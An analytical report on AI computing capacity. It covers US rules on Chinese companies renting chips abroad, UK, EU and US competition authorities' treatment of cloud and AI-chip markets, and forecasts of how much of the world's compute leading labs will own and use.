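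A data centre can check who owns a customer without learning much about the customer's work, but checking whether the customer is running a recommender could reveal much more. The billing records and basic technical data that operators already hold might not distinguish a recommender's training run from a chatbot's. The data centre could ask to inspect the customer's code, but that would expose trade secrets and perhaps personal data. It could instead accept a written statement, which protects privacy but is easy to falsify.

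#### Enforcement

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier or operator knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot escape the requirement simply by not asking. Still, a server maker two steps away from the user may have no reason for suspicion, and the ultimate parent of a new cloud company can be hard to find when the holding structure is in the Cayman Islands.

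The penalties are also a stronger deterrent for an operator that wants next year's Nvidia chips than for one that has all the chips it needs, which may care less about "future export restrictions", at least until its hardware ages. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls, and Malaysia's government has said that data centres there must follow the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Enforcement may therefore depend as much on the host government as on BIS.

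#### Lost business

Critics warn that American cloud companies will lose customers under such rules. Oracle will probably lose its work for ByteDance abroad if BIS refuses a licence. But some US-owned clouds may gain business, because they keep easier access to chips in the five listed countries and can still serve Chinese customers from data centres in the United States.

Southeast Asian companies have more to lose. Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market, and the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre that serves them, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Lenders reacted within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though no deal had been cancelled. Nvidia, which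 had opposed tighter rules on overseas data centres, told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026).

The lasting effect may be smaller than these early losses. Banks and suppliers tend to pause when they do not yet know how a regulator will handle license applications, and BIS has not committed to refusing them. Operators with American tenants can fill some of the space with them. DayOne has less room to adjust because two customers provide 84% of its revenue.

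### Rented capacity that no dataset measures

No public dataset records how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent outside China. Cloud companies know who pays them but do not publish totals by customer nationality.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that Chinese companies could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The estimate starts from the roughly 16 million H100e that the post attributes to the main American providers and allows for what US labs rent. The lower figure would raise the capacity available to Chinese companies, owned and rented, from about 5% of the world total to about 8%, and the higher figure would raise it to about half.

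I don't think the upper figure is realistic. It seems to assume that almost all the capacity American providers had left after serving US labs could go to Chinese customers, although banks, drug companies and the providers' own products also use it. The calculation also starts from American providers, so it may miss fleets like Aolani's. The lower figure is more useful, because even that would equal two-thirds of the capacity Chinese companies own.

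Illegal exports are a separate unknown, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e over 2024 and 2025.

Licence applications under the November rule should give BIS its first systematic record of which Chinese companies rent how much, and from whom. The record will leave out data centres in the United States, rentals below the threshold and exempt recommenders, and BIS may never publish it. The timing will also complicate comparisons with earlier years, because a count taken in December 2026 could fall at an unusual peak. In the week before the rule appeared, Reuters reported that large Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad.

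## How competition authorities define the market for rented computing

Competition authorities want to know who can offer computing capacity to outside customers, so their rankings can differ greatly from a ranking of chip owners. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025. But *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the final decision of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, places Google a distant third among cloud companies, with a 5–10% share of basic cloud infrastructure in 2024. The two figures cover different years and regions, and the first counts the compute Google owns while the second counts the cloud infrastructure it supplies to customers.

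### From chips to market shares

An authority starts by defining a market, which is a set of products that customers treat as substitutes, sold in a particular area. It usually applies the hypothetical monopolist test, which supposes that one company sells all of a product and permanently raises its price by a small amount, typically 5–10%. If enough customers would leave to make the increase unprofitable, the product has close substitutes, and the authority adds them to the market.

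Suppose a monopolist rents out 1,000 servers at $100 each, and each costs $60 to provide. It makes $40 per server, or $40,000. At $105 it would make $45 per server, so the increase pays off unless it loses more than this share of its customers:

1 − (40 ÷ 45) = 11%

If fewer than 11% of customers would leave, these servers are a market of their own. Authorities rarely have data this good, and the CMA says it often uses the test only as a way to think about substitutes.

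The authority then works out each supplier's share, usually from sales to outside customers. The table shows three invented companies. A uses all of its chips itself, B rents out all of its chips, and C uses some and rents out the rest.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips owned (H100e) | 600,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Share of chips owned | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Rented to outsiders (H100e) | 0 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
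| Share of rented capacity | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Price per H100e-hour | none | $2 | $3 |
| Share of rental revenue | 0% | 57% | 43% |

A owns the most chips but has no share of the rental market, which B leads despite owning the fewest. In 2025, Meta was roughly in A's position, CoreWeave in B's and Google in C's. C's share also depends on whether the market is measured in revenue or computing power, because C charges more than B for the same computing power.

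Leaving out captive use can make a market look more stable than it is. If A began renting out a quarter of its chips, its share of rented capacity would rise from zero to 33% and B's would fall from 67% to 44%, without anyone buying a chip. SpaceX made this kind of move in May 2026. Authorities can allow for such changes. Under its guidelines, for example, the CMA should consider competitive pressure from outside the market as well as shares within it.

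### AI chips as a separate market in the UK

The CMA's investigation covered two layers of cloud services. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is raw computing, storage and networking. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds tools for building and running software. In its provisional decision of January 2025, the CMA treated them as separate markets spanning the UK and the European Economic Area. Customers use data centres outside the UK, but many want them nearby for speed or legal reasons. None of the customers the CMA asked considered the Chinese provider Alibaba a suitable alternative.

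The provisional decision also separated ordinary servers from "accelerated compute", meaning services based on AI chips. The final decision likewise treats the two as poor substitutes, so its IaaS market shares exclude accelerated compute.

Much of the evidence came from customers' needs. One AI developer had used ordinary processors but switched to GPUs as its models grew. Businesses with ordinary software had no reason to switch to GPUs, because GPUs cost more and are harder to set up. AI chips stayed scarce even when cloud companies had spare ordinary servers, which suggests that suppliers could not easily turn one kind of capacity into the other. Cloud companies also tracked their AI capacity separately in internal documents.

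The CMA cites an estimate that building an AI model costs at least 33 times as much on chips that are not state-of-the-art as on the best ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks. It compares better and worse AI chips, so by itself it could just as well support a separate market for each generation of GPU.

One cloud company, whose name the CMA withheld, objected that ordinary processors can also train and run AI models. The CMA replied that the same company had said most of its AI customers used GPUs, and that its internal documents on AI infrastructure discussed only investment in AI chips. Another provider argued that AI developers have much the same needs as other high-performance computing customers, such as engineers who simulate fluid flow. This second objection concerns the type of customer, which is part of the CMA's definition. The CMA's *Glossary* defines accelerated compute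 partly as capacity and services tailored to people who develop or deploy large AI models. A simulation company may rent the same GPUs, but it is not the kind of customer that definition describes.

A broader complaint is that the CMA left out AI, the fastest-changing part of the industry. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* argues that AI had brought in heavy investment from established companies and newcomers, including Oracle and Nvidia, and that leaving AI out made the market look static. Microsoft had made a similar point.

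The CMA said that AI had "yet to materially alter" competition in cloud services, and that the customers for accelerated compute were few and mostly AI developers. It expected AI to matter more over time. Its assessment was reasonable for ordinary business customers in 2024, but the number of customers is a poor measure of this market's size. Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on compute worldwide in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of what all UK customers spent on cloud services in 2024.

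Adding AI chips to the market definition might not have helped the largest companies' case much either. The CMA considers Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google strong suppliers of accelerated compute and most other cloud companies much weaker. Its summary gives no market shares for AI chips, so it does not show how concentrated that market is.

### Companies that run their own computers

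Businesses can also supply their own computing by buying servers instead of renting them. AWS and Google argued that this option restrains cloud prices, so the market should include it. AWS relied on surveys. In one, 65% of organisations that had moved work away from a very large cloud had moved it to their own servers. In another, 83% of chief information officers planned to move some work back from the cloud in 2024, to their own servers or a private cloud.

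The CMA gave these surveys little weight because they measured switching for any reason, while the hypothetical monopolist test concerns customers who would leave because of a price rise. A company that moves a program back from the cloud because it ran too slowly there shows little about how customers respond to prices. The surveys also counted a customer that moved one program the same as one that moved everything. Most of the large customers that the CMA asked said that their own servers were not a good substitute, so it left self-supply out of the market.

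That conclusion is convincing for ordinary business software but less so for AI. Research by the firm Jigsaw for the CMA found that high cloud costs had led some customers to set up private data centres, and machine learning on GPUs was one of the expensive uses. The largest AI developers have gone much further. Anthropic now leases chips and puts them in dedicated data centres, and xAI bought its own chips for Colossus. A study of the AI market might therefore have to treat self-supply as a real alternative for a few customers who account for much of the demand.

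The CMA also excluded private clouds, which it defines as clouds that only one customer uses. A cluster like Abilene, which Oracle equips for OpenAI alone, could therefore fall outside the public cloud market even though one company rents it from another. Market shares might then leave out some of the world's largest rental contracts.

Specialist providers are nearly absent for a different reason. The CMA noted that some companies, whose names it removed, focus heavily on AI chips and sell little ordinary computing, and it used this as evidence that the markets for the two differ. A company like CoreWeave would therefore have almost no share of the IaaS market, however many GPUs it rented out.

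### The shares the CMA found

The CMA publishes shares as ranges to protect companies' confidential figures.

| Provider | IaaS, 2023 (provisional decision) | IaaS, 2024 (final decision) | PaaS, 2024 (final decision) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | 40–50% | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Google | much lower than the other two | 5–10% | 5–10% |

AWS's move to a lower range could reflect a fall of only one or two percentage points. But the final decision confirms that its IaaS share had fallen since 2020 while Microsoft's had grown.

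To calculate revenue shares, the CMA asked cloud companies for their sales by service and sorted each service into a layer. For companies it had not asked, it bought estimates from the research firms IDC and Synergy, and averaged the two where both covered the same company. According to *Appendix D* to the CMA's provisional decision, several providers identified UK revenue by the customer's billing address. The UK figures could therefore include a London start-up's spending on chips rented in Norway and omit an American lab's spending on chips rented in London. Some revenue from AI chips remained in the figures because companies could not always separate it, but the CMA understood the amount to be small.

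The CMA also collected data-centre capacity in megawatts, including from CoreWeave. These figures combine capacity for AI chips and ordinary servers, and again the CMA understood the AI share to be small. But the requested data ran to 2026, and that assumption is harder to defend for the later years.

Of the three largest providers, Microsoft gained the most new customers in 2023 among those spending at least $1,000 a year, but AWS gained the most among those spending at least $10,000.

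The CMA and AWS also disagreed about how to calculate market concentration. Both used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all the percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Two companies with 30–40% each would together contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points. AWS calculated the index for IaaS and PaaS together, which the CMA rejected because it considers them separate markets. The CMA admits that both sides' results are too high because they treat all the small suppliers in "other" as one company. If "other" has 20% of the market, it adds 400 points as one company but only 20 points as twenty companies with 1% each.

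### What the UK did about its findings

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, partly because providers charge fees to move data out and partly because providers' services work differently from one another. AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Microsoft also made some of its software more expensive or less useful on rivals' clouds, which made it harder for AWS and Google to compete. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above a competitive level, UK customers would pay about £500 million more a year.

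The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for how they treat customers. Both companies attacked the report, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. On 31 March 2026, the board decided not to prioritise cloud investigations for the time being, which the law firm Macfarlanes called a surprise. The board instead opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, and the law firm Steptoe reports that the CMA accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services. The UK has found that competition is weak but has not made a binding designation of either cloud company.

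### The European Commission's gatekeepers

The European Union went further in December 2026 under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which lets the European Commission name a company a "gatekeeper" for a service that many businesses need to reach their customers. On 8 December, the Commission announced that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure are the first cloud gatekeepers (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). They have until early June 2027 to comply.

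AWS and Azure do not meet the DMA's numerical thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). The Commission can still designate a service if an investigation finds that it is an important gateway. It noted that AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU, have led for nearly two decades, and use proprietary features that make it hard to leave. It mentioned investment in AI only as reinforcing these advantages.

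*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objected that the Commission had left out Google. The Commission looked at how many businesses depend on a cloud and how easily they can leave it, and on those grounds AWS and Azure are stronger candidates than Google. Google's omission would be odd if the test were chip ownership.

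The new duties include making data easier to move and letting customers switch between software services offered through the clouds (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. These rules should help a retailer that wants to leave AWS more than an AI lab, which may have committed to pay for particular capacity for years. A third investigation, into whether the DMA suits cloud services, is still open.

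### Cloud companies' stakes in AI labs

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the cloud companies' investments in their own customers. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, according to the FTC. All three also develop their own AI models.

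FTC staff found that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. In return for investing, the cloud companies got equity, a share of the labs' revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The FTC said the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing and engineers. According to Tech Monitor, staff also worried that labs would find it harder to switch suppliers and that cloud companies would learn sensitive details about the labs.

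The staff raised these as concerns and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Most of their data ended in September 2024, before the huge contracts of 2025 and 2026. Ferguson (2025), joined by a second commissioner, disagreed with part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

Required spending can also distort market shares. Suppose customers spend $20 billion a year on rented AI computing, and one cloud company receives $5 billion of it, or 25%. The company then invests $4 billion in a lab, which must spend $3 billion of it on the company's cloud the following year. If nothing else changes, the company's share rises to $8 billion of $23 billion, or about 35%. The lab uses the extra capacity, but the cloud company's own investment helped pay for it.

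If an authority treated the investor and the lab as one entity, the lab's $3 billion would become captive use and the share would return to 25%. Neither the CMA's cloud investigation nor the FTC's study does this. The CMA comes closest when it counts partnerships with AI developers among the strengths of Microsoft, AWS and Google as "vertically integrated" suppliers, but it still describes those developers as customers.

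An investment does not by itself make a lab and its supplier one entity under merger law. That depends on how much power the investor has over the lab's decisions, through votes, board seats and contractual rights as well as money. In merger reviews that ended in 2024 and 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google's parent Alphabet had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

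Anthropic is also an example of why a looser rule, based on investment alone, would fail. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it. Under that rule, Anthropic would be part of both companies, and an authority could end up treating two rival clouds as one supplier.

A full acquisition can turn an outside customer's use into captive use. Cursor was an outside customer of Colossus 2 until SpaceX bought Cursor, and its work there then became captive use. A market share based on revenue would probably have missed Cursor both before and after the acquisition, because it had not paid in cash.

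## Forecasts of who will own and use computing capacity

Forecasters of AI progress have to predict how many chips the world will have in a few years and how many each lab will be able to use. A lab's compute can grow because the world's total grows or because the lab takes a larger share. The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 and Epoch AI's analysis of May 2026 both separate these two sources of growth, and enough time has passed to test parts of each.

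### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplies the scenario's estimates of computing capacity and lists the companies that own chips separately from those that use them. Its unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), is practically the same as Epoch AI's.

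Dean expected world compute to grow for two reasons:

yearly growth = 1.35 (better chips) × 1.65 (more chips) = about 2.2

The 1.65 figure depends on the supply of fast memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Dean expected the output of both to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The forecast uses a slightly higher overall rate, 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, capacity grows from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to about 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million by December 2027.

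Dean expected each of the top two or three AI companies to be using 15 to 20% of the total by then. The leader's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, because its share would rise 1.5-fold a year while the world's total compute also grew. The table shows the main shares of world compute, with OpenAI assumed to be the leader.

| Company | Owned, end of 2024 | Owned, December 2027 | Used for frontier AI, end of 2024 | Used for frontier AI, December 2027 |
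| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 21% | 18% | 6% | 16% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% | 2% | 12% |
| OpenAI | none | 6% | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | none | no separate figure | 4% | 11% |

The 12% for xAI is apparently a slip, because Dean derived it from the chips xAI would own, which come to 9%.

Dean's forecast of the world total has held up well so far. It counted chips produced, so its 18 million is best compared with the roughly 20 million H100e that designers had sold by the end of 2025. But Dean's starting figure was too high and the assumed growth was too low, and these errors partly cancelled out. Dean put the world's stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies a starting figure of just under 7 million. From 20 million, growth of 2.25-fold a year would still bring the total to about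 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean's forecast for owners was less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Google added about 3.6 million H100e in 2025, compared with the 2.2 million Dean expected, and that xAI added about 0.4 million rather than 1.3 million. Only the forecast for Meta was close. Dean also expected the combined share of Oracle, CoreWeave and the smaller American owners to fall from 18% of the world total to 9% by 2027, but Oracle and CoreWeave alone had about 9% at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic still mostly rent or lease their computing capacity, whereas Dean expected the leading lab to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to spend about $90 billion on 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027.

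The forecast for the leading user was much more accurate. Dean predicted that the leader would have 9% of world compute around the end of 2025, and OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e was 8.7% of the chips sold. The errors about owners may have had little effect on this forecast because OpenAI could rent from whichever company had bought the chips.

Dean also separated Chinese ownership from Chinese use. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024, China's four largest technology companies owned 9% of world compute, and owners outside the United States and China had another 9%. Dean assumed that Chinese companies used half of that second 9%, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, which brought China's share of use to about 14%. Dean forecasts that this share will be around 13% in 2027. The forecast is less certain because of the US rule of November 2026 on remote access, which could cut off much of the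 capacity that Chinese companies rent.

### The labs' share of world compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the five leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, models that anyone can download and run, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other uses.

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents were about 11% of operating capacity if chips took one quarter to deploy (16 million running), or 14.5% if they took two (12 million running). Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 15%.

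Epoch AI's medians for the five labs add up to 6.15 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. The 51%, which would put the labs above half, is inconsistent because the longer lag that lowers the total to 12 million also lowers the estimates for the labs. Google and Meta would have had fewer of their purchased chips running, so Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs would have had less to use. Epoch AI puts the operating share of Google's chips at 0.55 for a lag of two quarters, the longest it considers likely, compared with a median of 0.69. For Meta, the share falls from 0.74 to 0.62.

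OpenAI's estimate falls too, because a longer lag implies an older, less efficient mix of chips. The same applies to Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs, but not to its Trainium chips.

| Million H100e, end of 2025 | Published medians | Recalculated for a two-quarter lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | about 1.45 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | about 1.26 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | about 1.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | about 0.83 |
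| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Five labs | 6.15 | about 5.3 |
| World, operating | 16 | 12 |
| Five labs' share | 38% | 44% |

The labs' share stays below half even with the longer lag. DeepMind's share hardly changes (10% in one column and 10.5% in the other) because its compute and the world total shrink together. SpaceXAI's share rises most, from 4% to 5%, because its estimate comes from data centres known to be running.

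The result is only probable. DeepMind's interval alone extends almost 1 million H100e above its median, and hosted inference of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might raise the labs' share by up to 5 percentage points.

### How long the labs can outgrow the world

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. Epoch AI calls the unused difference between the labs' compute and the world's "headroom", and asks how long it would last if the top two labs kept growing faster than everyone else:

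share after *n* years = starting share × (labs' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)ⁿ

Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's operating compute, and that their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year. It doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ = 84% after five. The starting share is reasonable, since the two labs had about 18% of operating compute by the published medians and 21% with a two-quarter lag. The result depends much more on the gap between the growth rates than on the starting share.

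| Starting share | Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to double the share | Share after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 84% |
| 15% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 63% |
| 20% | 3.5× | 3× | 4.5 | 43% |
| 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | Impossible; reaches 100% in 3.7 years |

The 2.6 in the last row is the factor by which the world's computing capacity grew over the most recent year Epoch AI has measured. If the world kept growing at that rate and the labs kept growing fourfold a year, the labs would use up the headroom before 2030.

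Once the labs use nearly all the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI assumes that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so fourfold annual growth would require spending to rise about threefold every year (4 ÷ 1.3). If the world spent $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2027, it would have to spend about $9.5 trillion in 2029, roughly 9% of the world economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the labs' compute would grow more slowly, but it would still grow because even constant spending adds chips every year.

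Chip production may also slow for physical reasons. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's, predicts that growth in the world's computing capacity will fall from about 2.2-fold a year in 2026 to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main cause in this forecast is a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A lab that had used up its headroom by then could grow its capacity only about 1.25-fold a year.

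#### Demand outside the labs

The labs' share of computing capacity can rise without other users giving up chips. In Epoch AI's example, everyone else's compute still grows 2.75-fold in the first year and about 1.3-fold in the fifth. But the example assumes that total world compute triples each year. If it grew 2.25-fold a year and the labs' compute tripled, the labs' share would follow the same path, but the compute left for everything else, such as Google's adverts and banks' models, would shrink by about 4% in the fifth year.

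Epoch AI expects the two labs to gain a larger share of computing capacity because demand for their models has grown so fast, especially for coding. It also thinks the labs are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026. Higher prices should push out customers who earn less from each chip. However, many of the chips the labs don't use are under long contracts, and Google and Meta can keep theirs for recommendation systems however high rental prices go. Demand for freely available models may also be growing quickly.

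### Forecasts from the second half of 2026

The gap in growth rates seems likely to last through 2026. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, up from 1.9 and 1.4 respectively. After that, the gap may nearly close. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, projects that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Europe 2031 puts the starting point at about 30 gigawatts.

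| End of year | World | World's growth | Anthropic | Anthropic's growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 30 GW | | 1.4 GW | |
| 2026 | 60 GW | 2.0× | 5 GW | 3.6× |
| 2027 | 110 GW | 1.8× | 9.5 GW | 1.9× |
| 2028 | 180 GW | 1.6× | over 15 GW | at least 1.6× |

The columns may mix IT power with whole-site power, so their growth rates are more informative than Anthropic's share of the total. On these figures, Anthropic would gain share rapidly in 2026 and then grow about as fast as the world total. OpenAI might keep gaining share for longer. It expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would roughly double that year.

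Patel draws a much stronger conclusion, that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. He argues that they will take half of new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the last generation. But the other half of the new capacity will also have the new chips, so a group that starts below half and takes exactly half of the additions can never pass half.

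Suppose the two labs use 20% of the 60 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and take half of the 50 gigawatts added in 2027, with new chips four times as efficient. Counted in gigawatts of old chips, they would have 12 + (25 × 4) = 112 out of 60 + (50 × 4) = 260, or 43%. To pass half of the total in 2028, they would need more than 56% of that year's additions. Together, the plans described above add only about 11 gigawatts in 2027, just over a fifth of the world's 50.

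The labs' share also depends on whether the world builds as much as Patel expects. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) estimate 43 to 50 gigawatts for 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25. They reply that 40 campuses due in 2027, totaling over 24 gigawatts, are already at an advanced stage of construction, which makes his figure look too low. They also warn that the shortage could move from buildings to chips, leaving some of the new capacity unused for a while.

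Delays could hurt the labs more than other users, because so much of their growth depends on very large sites. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects were delayed. A 30-megawatt site full of GB200s holds about 36,000 H100e, and replacing one delayed gigawatt would take more than 30 such sites.

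Signed contracts suggest an even larger share for the two labs than Patel does, but they are a poor measure of future shares. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. These totals leave out a large part of future supply, because Google and Meta need no such contracts for chips they buy for themselves. They also include sums that customers may never spend. Anthropic's filings list $441.7 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable, but most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

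Forecasters disagree on how much AI computing capacity exists today. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) starts from 2.3 gigawatts in mid-2026. That is less than OpenAI and Anthropic together had at the end of 2025, so Structure Research must be using a much narrower definition of AI capacity. Growth to 150 gigawatts would be a 66-fold increase from its base, but only a fivefold increase from Europe 2031's base of 30 gigawatts.

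### Using ownership to forecast model progress

A forecaster who measured each lab's resources by ownership would count all of Google's 5 million H100e as DeepMind's, rather than about 1.6 million. Assuming the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Dean expected of a leading lab, the forecaster would predict that DeepMind could train a model of a given size about 11 months earlier than it could. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little computing capacity, would appear unable to train frontier models.

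Counting purchases would also give the wrong growth rates. In Dean's forecast, Google's stock of chips grows tenfold between the end of 2024 and December 2027, from about 1.8 million to 18 million H100e. The compute Google devotes to frontier AI grows about 31-fold, from 0.5 million to 16 million H100e, because the share of its stock used for that purpose also rises, from 30% to 90%. A count of purchases would not include that shift, or transfers between labs such as SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

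Use is a better starting point, but it still has to be divided among a lab's activities. For a model in training from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean multiplied world compute by the leader's share and by the part of its compute that goes to training:

18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 = about 650,000 H100e

At 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second per chip and 30% utilisation, eight months of this comes to about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Dean expected the leading company to use 30% of its 2025 compute to serve customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, so less was left for training and experiments than Dean assumed.

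AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute had grown mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group was very uncertain, but its best guess in February 2026 was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025.
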